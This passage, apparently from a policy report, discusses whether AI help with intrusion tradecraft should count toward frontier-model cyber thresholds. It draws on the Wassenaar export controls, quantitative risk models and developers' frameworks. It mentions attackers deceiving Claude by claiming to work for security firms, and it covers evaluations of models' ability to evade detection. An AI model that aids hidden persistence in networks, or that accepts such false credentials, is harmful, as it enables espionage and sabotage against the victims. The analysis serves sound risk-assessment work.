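The export-control definition excluded purely destructive malware, according to an official FAQ that Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, quoted in his comments on the American proposal. Anthropic's threshold is nearly the reverse. It covers destructive attacks and mentions hard-to-detect intrusions only as an example of them.

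Wassenaar's members then chose not to control intrusion software itself. They controlled systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and "technology", meaning technical information, for developing it. At the fisheries ministry, the backdoor on the server would be intrusion software, which anyone could export freely, but the program the operator uses to send it commands would need a licence. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the drafters left malware uncontrolled because controlling it would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples.

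An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the ministry's own administration tools may not need any of this software. Volt Typhoon mostly works this way, so even a perfectly enforced control on intrusion tools would have missed much of its tradecraft.

### The American proposal

The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014, according to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019). The United States doesn't adopt Wassenaar's changes automatically, so the Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015. The digital rights group EFF (2015) complained that the proposal went further than Wassenaar required.

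Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. Officials would normally have refused one for any product with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the rule would cover some penetration-testing products, which security professionals use to attack clients' systems with permission. It would also have covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities.

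Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the rule might require the company to get thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Its engineers worked in many countries, so the rule could have covered their emails, bug reports and even some conversations. Martin and Willis argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to get it fixed.

American rules also treat giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, so he feared the rule would restrict what he could discuss with his research group.

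Bratus listed defensive tools that the wording appeared to cover. One was the malware sandbox, an isolated environment where defenders run captured malware to see what it does. Sandboxes are designed to communicate with intrusion software. In another case, Cisco had released a tool that attacked a piece of ransomware to recover its victims' files. Bratus thought the tool itself met every part of the definition, so software built to deliver it would have needed a licence.

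He also thought the drafters had misunderstood how researchers work. Besides exchanging samples, researchers need explanations of how the malware works and tools that automate the analysis. The proposal didn't control the samples, but it did control much of the rest.

In an earlier article on how Wassenaar's wording could harm security research, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) traced these problems to Wassenaar's definition, which treats techniques that programmers use for many purposes as signs of bad intent. For example, BlackICE, an early Windows firewall, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran.

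They suggested controlling "exfiltration software" instead, defined roughly as software that sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or of the computer's user or administrator. This definition fits spyware, which is useless unless it sends something back, but it fits long-term sabotage less well, because an intruder waiting inside a water utility may send out very little.

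Access Now, another digital rights group, attributed some of the controversy to misunderstanding, partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the controls, and a reader could easily assume that everything meeting the definition needed a licence. But this doesn't answer the objection about sandboxes, which concerns tools that the rule did control.

The phrase "specially designed" could have protected some defensive tools, but it was hard to apply. Just Security asked when a line of code is specially designed to install intrusion software rather than programs in general.

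### Narrower wording and wide exemptions

The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would not implement the controls and would try to have them deleted. The other members refused to narrow them that year, but in December 2017 they accepted three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes:

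- The controls now apply to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, where they had previously applied to tools for operating or communicating with it.
- They no longer apply to software that only provides basic updates, if the system's owner or administrator authorises them.
- They no longer apply to technology that people exchange to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to an incident.

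The new C2 wording covers a narrower function. A sandbox communicates with malware, but it would be odd to say it commands the malware. The other two changes depend on permission and purpose. Members did not change the definition of intrusion software, and Hinck pointed out that legitimate tools might still fall under it when used for neither of the exempt purposes.

The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies make many exports without applying for a licence. In simplified form, it works like this:

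| Who receives the software | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
| A government body in a country on any of five US lists of concern | No, with narrow exceptions |
| A private organisation in a country on either of two of those lists | Only if it is a bank, an insurer, a civilian health provider or a US subsidiary, or if the purpose is fixing a vulnerability or responding to an incident |
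| Anyone else | Yes |
| Anyone, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of planned unauthorised use | No |

The definition determines which tools the rule covers. The recipient, the country and the purpose then determine whether the exporter needs a licence, and nothing in the table refers to what the software does.

The Commerce Department's estimates suggest that the ACE exception would exempt most shipments in the new intrusion-software categories from licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 170 new licence applications a year from all exporters, although Google alone had feared thousands under the earlier proposal. Only about 50 of the 170 concerned the new categories. About 1,010 shipments in those categories would qualify for ACE, or roughly 20 for each one that needed a licence. These figures are rough because the bureau had no trade data for the new categories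 and started from the total value of American exports of telecoms and computer services.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the rule also doesn't cover published software, which attackers can download as easily as defenders. Many commercial penetration-testing products stay under older encryption rules. Intrusion software that can also command other intrusion software still counts as intrusion software, so the new controls don't apply to it.

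Judging purpose is difficult. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, an exercise in which one team attacks and another defends can be exempt if it helps the participants find and fix weaknesses. Training a foreign organisation to exploit a particular flaw in an offensive operation is not exempt. Under the same guidance, an exporter should consider who is receiving the training, why, what it includes, and how they will use it. A customer can lie about most of this, as GTG-1002's operators did when they told Claude that they worked for security companies. AI developers face the same problem with their trusted-access programmes.

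Rules based on the user can also exclude real defenders. If the fisheries ministry's country were on one of the five lists, an American company could not use ACE to send C2 software to the ministry's SOC, even to help it rehearse responding to an intrusion. The company could still share technical information about an actual intrusion to help the ministry respond.

The Commerce Department amended the exception in May 2022. As Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022) explains, the change reduced what exporters could send to some government users in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. For example, exporters could previously send digital traces of an attack on a bank to government bodies there without a licence. Afterwards, only police and courts investigating the attack, and national incident response teams, could receive them without one.

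The amended rule also specifies in much more detail who counts as a government. For instance, an airline counts if a state controls at least 25% of its voting shares. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the US government's online copy of the rule, showed no later amendment to the exception as of August 6, 2026.

### Signs of an effect

Little public evidence shows that the controls have kept intrusion tools from people who would misuse them. EU countries received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024, of which they approved 293 and refused 13, according to the Council of the EU. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that only 18 applications concerned intrusion software, compared with 233 for systems that intercept telecommunications.

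The low number of refusals could mean that the controls stop very little, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal, in which case the controls would be working without leaving a record. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. According to Quartz (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that EU countries publish the types of technology and the destinations separately, so nobody can see which tools went to which countries.

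Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, say that complexity and a lack of guidance limit the controls' usefulness. Governments still needed such a guide more than twelve years after Wassenaar agreed on the definition. Licensing also affects only suppliers who comply. It may restrain a company that sells spyware to governments, but an intelligence service that writes its own tools has no reason to apply for a licence.

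### How far the comparison with AI goes

A definition of AI hazard based on evasion or command and control would probably run into the same difficulty with defenders. But exporting a tool differs in important ways from offering an AI model.

A licensing officer can examine a specific product and ask what its makers designed it to do, and a program for commanding backdoors either falls within the controls or doesn't. General-purpose AI models aren't specially designed for intrusion, and their abilities come in degrees. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was middling at evasion in Irregular's tests. AI developers can therefore set a threshold based on how well a model performs and how much it adds to what attackers could already do, an option Wassenaar's negotiators lacked. A model with ordinary knowledge of evasion need not reach that threshold.

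Export controls also depend on a transfer, and most people who use a powerful AI model never receive a copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and that its regulations don't cover services. Other governments may disagree. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) reports that countries differ on how they apply export controls to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. Downloading an open-weight model is a transfer, but if anyone can download it, the exemption for published software might well apply.

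Much of the help the operator at the fisheries ministry would want is advice, which these rules were never meant to restrict. Under the American guidance, describing attackers' tactics and techniques needs no licence. An AI model can adapt such a description to a particular ministry and keep revising it for eighteen months, which makes its advice considerably more useful than a published report.

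Exemptions by purpose may work better for hosted AI models than they have for exports. An exporter has to judge a customer's purpose before handing over the software, and may never see how the customer uses it. The provider of a hosted model can watch what a customer asks for over many months and withdraw access if the requests don't fit the stated purpose, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. But the developer of an open-weight model can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

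## Should AI help with this tradecraft count as a hazard?

If tradecraft counted as a hazard, a model's skill at it could help push the model over a capability threshold, and the developer would then have to add safeguards. The skills would stay legal, and models could still discuss them. Developers already test how well their models break into systems, so the disagreement is over how much danger tradecraft adds to that ability, and whether the added danger justifies the burden of including tradecraft.

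### When break-ins become cheap

The main argument for inclusion concerns bottlenecks. An intruder who wants eighteen months of the fisheries ministry's papers has to get in and then stay in, so the chance of success is

chance of getting in × chance of holding access once in.

Suppose a model's advice raises the chance of holding access from 0.1 to 0.5. The figures in this example are invented, to show how the argument works:

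| Chance of getting in | Success without the advice | Success with the advice | Added by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The same advice on staying in after a break-in produces 20 extra successful campaigns per 1,000 attempts when break-ins are hard and 320 when they are easy. Models are getting much better at breaking in, as AISI's Zero Energy results show. Help with staying in could therefore become more dangerous even if models don't get better at giving it.

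A developer who measures uplift only as a ratio would miss this, because the advice makes success five times as likely in both rows.

Measuring each stage's share of the work can also mislead. Rodriguez and colleagues rarely found installing a backdoor to be a bottleneck, because it seldom took 10% of an attack's resources. But a stage's share also depends on the other stages. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 50 to build the code and 6 to install the backdoor. If AI cuts the building time to 5 hours, the whole attack takes 55, and installation now accounts for 11% of it, which makes it a bottleneck even though it is no harder than before.

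When break-ins take little effort, losing access also matters less, since the intruder can break in again. In the second row of the table, an attempt without the advice succeeds 8% of the time. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success 34% of the time, not far below the 40% for a single attempt with the advice. A criminal willing to settle for any of five companies can make up for poor tradecraft by trying them all. The spy at the ministry can't rely on repeated attempts, because after the first discovery the ministry would be looking for intruders and might change its negotiating position.

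Saboteurs fall somewhere between the two. If they can take over a network in 15 hours, they have less reason to wait inside a water utility for five years. But by the time a crisis begins, the utility may have fixed the flaw they were counting on, so waiting inside is still safer.

### When the two chances depend on each other

The formula still works if the stages aren't independent, as long as the second probability is calculated only for intruders who got in. But a change in the first probability can also change the second.

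When the chance of getting in rises from 0.05 to 0.8, most of the victims are organisations that used to keep intruders out, and these probably have better security teams. Suppose the advice raises the chance of holding access from 0.1 to 0.5 at the 5% of organisations that were always easy to enter, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 at the 75% that have become so. The advice then adds 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.095, less than a third of the 0.32 in the table.

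Averages can also understate how many campaigns succeed. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.9 chance of getting in and a 0.9 chance of then staying in, while the other half have a 0.1 chance at each stage. The average is 0.5 for both stages, which suggests that 25% of campaigns succeed. The true figure is 41%, because the groups that are good at getting in are also good at staying in.

If AI models that are better at breaking in are also better at hiding, a threshold for break-ins will already catch the models that are best at hiding, and a tradecraft criterion would add little. GPT-6 Astra's results are weak evidence against this pattern, since its evasion score barely changed while its break-in scores rose sharply.

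The way an intruder gets in also affects how long they stay. A noisy break-in leaves evidence that an analyst may find months later, while a login with a stolen password may leave very little. A long stay can also help with the next break-in. The BRICKSTORM intruders, for example, copied source code that could help them find new flaws. A tester who scores each stage separately will miss these effects.

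### What published risk models assign to these skills

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of multiplication to whole attacks. The project, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, produced nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance that an attempt succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each MITRE tactic the attack requires, given success at the one before.

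They set out one model in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, they estimate that ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million. That comes to $102 million a year. The four tradecraft skills play only a small part in the calculation:

| Skill | Treatment in the ransomware model |
|---|---|
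| Persistence | Left out, because an attacker who finishes quickly may not need it |
| Covert infrastructure | Preparing tools and servers always succeeds; C2 succeeds 90% of the time |
| Operational security | No stage of its own, because the chances for other stages already include evading defences |
| Attribution avoidance | No stage |

By comparison, the attacker gets in 60% of the time and manages to run malicious code 50% of the time. These starting figures limit how much AI could add. If C2 never failed, attacks would succeed only 1.11 times as often (1/0.9), whereas perfect initial access would make them succeed 1.67 times as often. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask them about stages that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, so the experts gave no estimate of AI's effect on C2.

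Murray and colleagues leave persistence out of their model because they exclude any tactic whose failure wouldn't clearly ruin the attack. They acknowledge that this ignores tactics that make success more likely without being necessary. The exclusion keeps the model manageable, but it also prevents the model from showing whether AI help with persistence adds danger.

Some of the other scenarios depend more on tradecraft. In two of them, a state's hackers get inside a power company and wait for a crisis. In the larger of the two, about a million customers lose power when the hackers act. In another scenario, a leading state steals designs from a weapons manufacturer, and the model's results suggest that the AI available in 2025 would reduce the expected harm. The reasoning was that AI tools would slightly hinder the spies at several points, and these small losses multiply into a large one.

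That result is poor evidence that spies gain nothing from AI. The estimates came from five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. These experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues compared them with nine human experts on the ransomware model, and the humans expected much larger increases in harm. The model also measures AI ability with two sets of tasks, hacking puzzles and real software flaws, and neither tests whether an AI can keep access. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

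A different group at the University of California, Berkeley wants to use such models to set thresholds. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use in a simplified form. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are and how well a company filters its mail. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability, and arrows show which variables affect which. When new evidence changes the probabilities for one variable, the network updates the others.

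Their only worked example is phishing, and it ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, before most of this tradecraft begins. They give no probabilities for persistence or command and control.

The method could still suit tradecraft, partly because its arrows can represent dependencies, such as the one between a noisy break-in and early discovery. It can also combine expert opinion with a few tests by treating an expert's estimate as the result of a certain number of trials. Suppose an expert thinks a model has a 30% chance of keeping access for a month, and the analysts give that opinion the weight of ten trials. If the model then succeeds in seven of ten real trials, the combined estimate is (3 + 7)/20, or 50%.

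But half of that estimate is one person's opinion. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI cyber risks are often unavailable and that experts frequently disagree about how severe the threats are. A network for tradecraft would have to rely on opinion more than one for phishing, because millions of phishing attacks are recorded each year.

### Time inside and the fear of being caught

Another argument for inclusion is that intruders can do more harm the longer they stay. At a daily detection rate of 1%, the service would have access to the fisheries ministry for an average of about 100 of the 540 days of talks. At 0.13%, the rate that gives it an even chance of staying undetected until the talks end, the average is about 390 days. If each day of access does equal harm, better tradecraft nearly quadruples the total, even though the break-in is the same.

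An intruder gains far more on some days than on others. They might copy ten years of old files in one afternoon and find only a few new papers on each later visit. Someone waiting to sabotage a water utility does no damage until they act, so a fifth year inside adds little unless a crisis happens in that year. Time inside is a good guide to harm when the victim keeps producing new secrets, as the ministry does during the talks, but a worse guide for a one-off theft.

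Tradecraft could also increase the number of attacks by making attackers less afraid of being identified. In the ransomware model, this would appear as more attempts per group instead of a higher chance of success. If the ten groups each made 300 attempts a year instead of 200, the annual harm would rise from $102 million to about $154 million. The human experts argued that AI could allow more attacks by automating much of the slow technical work, but that groups might hold back because attacking more often could attract attention. The simulated experts mentioned the risk of detection by law enforcement in their estimates for the other scenarios.

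This argument applies mainly to criminals within reach of the police, since state hackers seldom face punishment even after governments name them. There is little evidence so far that AI would help criminals avoid identification, and the agents in *Synthetic APTs* didn't even clean up their traces.

### Reasons to leave tradecraft out

A threshold for break-ins may not be enough, even though a hidden way back into a network is no use to somebody who never got in, because attackers can buy access. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, a small criminal group buys stolen passwords, and in another, a group steals passwords to sell. Somebody who buys a working password may still need a lot of help with what comes after the break-in. The operator at the ministry started in the same position.

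Security professionals also need these skills, because a red team that imitates a patient spy has to avoid detection in the same ways. A definition written for attackers' tools can easily cover defenders' tools as well, as happened with the Wassenaar controls.

A developer can reduce this problem by giving verified professionals more help, as OpenAI does with Astra. Some defenders will still go without that help, such as a small company that can't get verified or a ministry in a country where the developer doesn't offer the programme. Counting this tradecraft as a hazard therefore harms some defenders, and the harm grows with the number of ordinary administrative tasks that the definition covers.

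Others point out that states already have these skills. The SolarWinds group stayed hidden without AI, and *AI Moves Deeper Into the Intrusion Cycle* (2026), by the security company QuoIntelligence, finds that AI hasn't changed the underlying tradecraft, including persistence, but has made it faster and cheaper.

Saving labor matters even to a state, because every intelligence service has a limited number of skilled people and has to choose its targets. GTG-20006, the Russian group that automated much of its upkeep, evidently thought the labor saved was worthwhile. The objection also applies only to groups that already have the skills. A criminal gang that gained the ability to operate like a patient intelligence service would be a new problem.

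There is better evidence for the objection that fast attacks don't need this tradecraft. Murray and colleagues cite one security company's estimate that ransomware attackers take about 17 hours on average to demand money. Another company found that ransomware attackers typically spent 4.5 days inside a network in 2022 and less than 24 hours in 2023. A model could do enormous damage at that speed even if it couldn't stay hidden for a week.

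Many ransomware attackers still establish persistence to protect access they have worked for. A third company found some form of it in 82% of the ransomware attacks it saw in 2022. The speed of ransomware is a good reason not to require long, hidden access for a high rating, but it doesn't justify ignoring a model that can provide such access.

The most practical objection is that nobody can easily measure whether a model meets a tradecraft criterion. Showing that a model can avoid detection as well as a patient spy could take 1,300 campaign-days. Without a practical test, a company could interpret the criterion however it liked.

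Jackson and colleagues find that existing thresholds already have much of this problem. They criticise undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", unclear baselines, and thresholds that don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. They also object to treating a threshold as a yes-or-no line when the evidence is probabilistic. These are good criticisms, but the vagueness of current thresholds doesn't justify adding another vague one.

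A better answer is to measure something easier, such as the change in attackers' costs or productivity. Jackson and colleagues note that several companies have put numbers in their frameworks. Magic, an AI developer, refers to a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed this.

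A tradecraft criterion could compare the hours of skilled work needed to keep an intruder in a test network for a month with and without the model. A tester could get a rough answer in weeks. If the model cut the work from 100 hours to 10, one operator could maintain ten intrusions in the time that one used to take. The test would measure less well how long a real security operations centre would take to notice them, so it would capture a reduction in labour better than an improvement in stealth.

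### Four ways to treat it

A developer could create a separate hazard category, with a threshold that a model could reach without finding any vulnerabilities. This would catch a model that is poor at breaking in but very good at advising the operator at the ministry. It would miss a model that attacks quickly and carelessly, so the developer would still need the existing cyber threshold. It would also cause the most false alarms, because renting servers and learning an office's routines are ordinary activities.

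None of the six companies whose thresholds the Frontier Model Forum compared has such a category. The nearest examples come from research, and studying a skill separately is a much smaller commitment than setting a threshold for it. Rodriguez and colleagues scored operational security as a separate skill, and the Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a think tank's study of how generative AI might help hackers, has a separate section on evading defences.

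The developer could instead treat tradecraft as an aggravating factor. It would first assess how well a model attacks, then raise the rating if the model could also keep an intruder hidden. This fits the two-stage formula, in which help with keeping access matters more when getting in is easy.

Anthropic comes closest to treating this tradecraft as an aggravating factor. Jackson and colleagues report that Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* describes novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as potentially important additions to its threshold criteria. An aggravating factor would catch models that are good at both breaking into systems and staying in them, but it would miss a model good only at staying. It also couldn't raise the rating of a model already at the top level, as Astra is under OpenAI's framework.

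A developer could also require tradecraft for any claim that a model can carry out an "end-to-end" attack, a phrase that OpenAI and Meta use without setting a duration. Meta's description of such an attack mentions getting into a network, finding and stealing sensitive data, gaining privileges and moving between machines. But the enabling ability it lists is solving complex CTF challenges as reliably as a professional. A company could therefore judge a model capable of a complete attack mainly from its score on CTF challenges, which end when the model finds a flag.

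Requiring 30 days of undetected access would fix that, but it would also exclude a model that could take over a company and demand a ransom within 17 hours. To avoid this, the developer could define both a short attack and a sustained one, and let either justify a high rating. Jackson and colleagues want tests to cover the whole kill chain, but that doesn't settle how long the attacker should have to keep access.

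The remaining option is to leave tradecraft out of thresholds and control it through usage rules. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI's 2025 framework relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse in general, with further thresholds planned. A developer can write such rules without running long tests, and can treat a verified red team differently from an anonymous user who asks for the same thing.

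Usage rules catch people who openly ask for help with an intrusion, and some people whose accounts look suspicious. They miss spies who use stolen accounts or split up their requests, and anyone running an open-weight model privately. They also don't stop a rival government from stealing the model, whereas a threshold can require stronger protection against theft before the model is released.

| Option | Would catch | Would miss | Closest published position |
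|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | Models that help intruders stay hidden, even if they are poor at breaking in | Fast, careless attacks, which need their own threshold | None among the six companies |
| Aggravating factor | Models that are good at both breaking in and staying | Models that are good only at staying | Anthropic, which names persistence as a possible addition |
| Required for "end-to-end" | Models that can run a long campaign alone | Ransomware and other fast attacks; models that only advise | OpenAI and Meta, which use the phrase but set no duration |
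| Usage rules only | People who ask openly or whose accounts look suspicious | Stolen accounts, split requests and open-weight models | xAI in 2025, for cyber misuse in general |

A developer could combine these options, for example by treating tradecraft as an aggravating factor, keeping its usage rules, and running a short test for a model that is good only at keeping access. The test would give the model a working password and put it up against competent defenders for about three weeks. If they found it within hours, as the AI defenders in *Synthetic APTs* often did, the developer would have little reason to pay for a longer test of that model. If the model lasted all three weeks, the developer would have good reason to test whether it could last 300 days.
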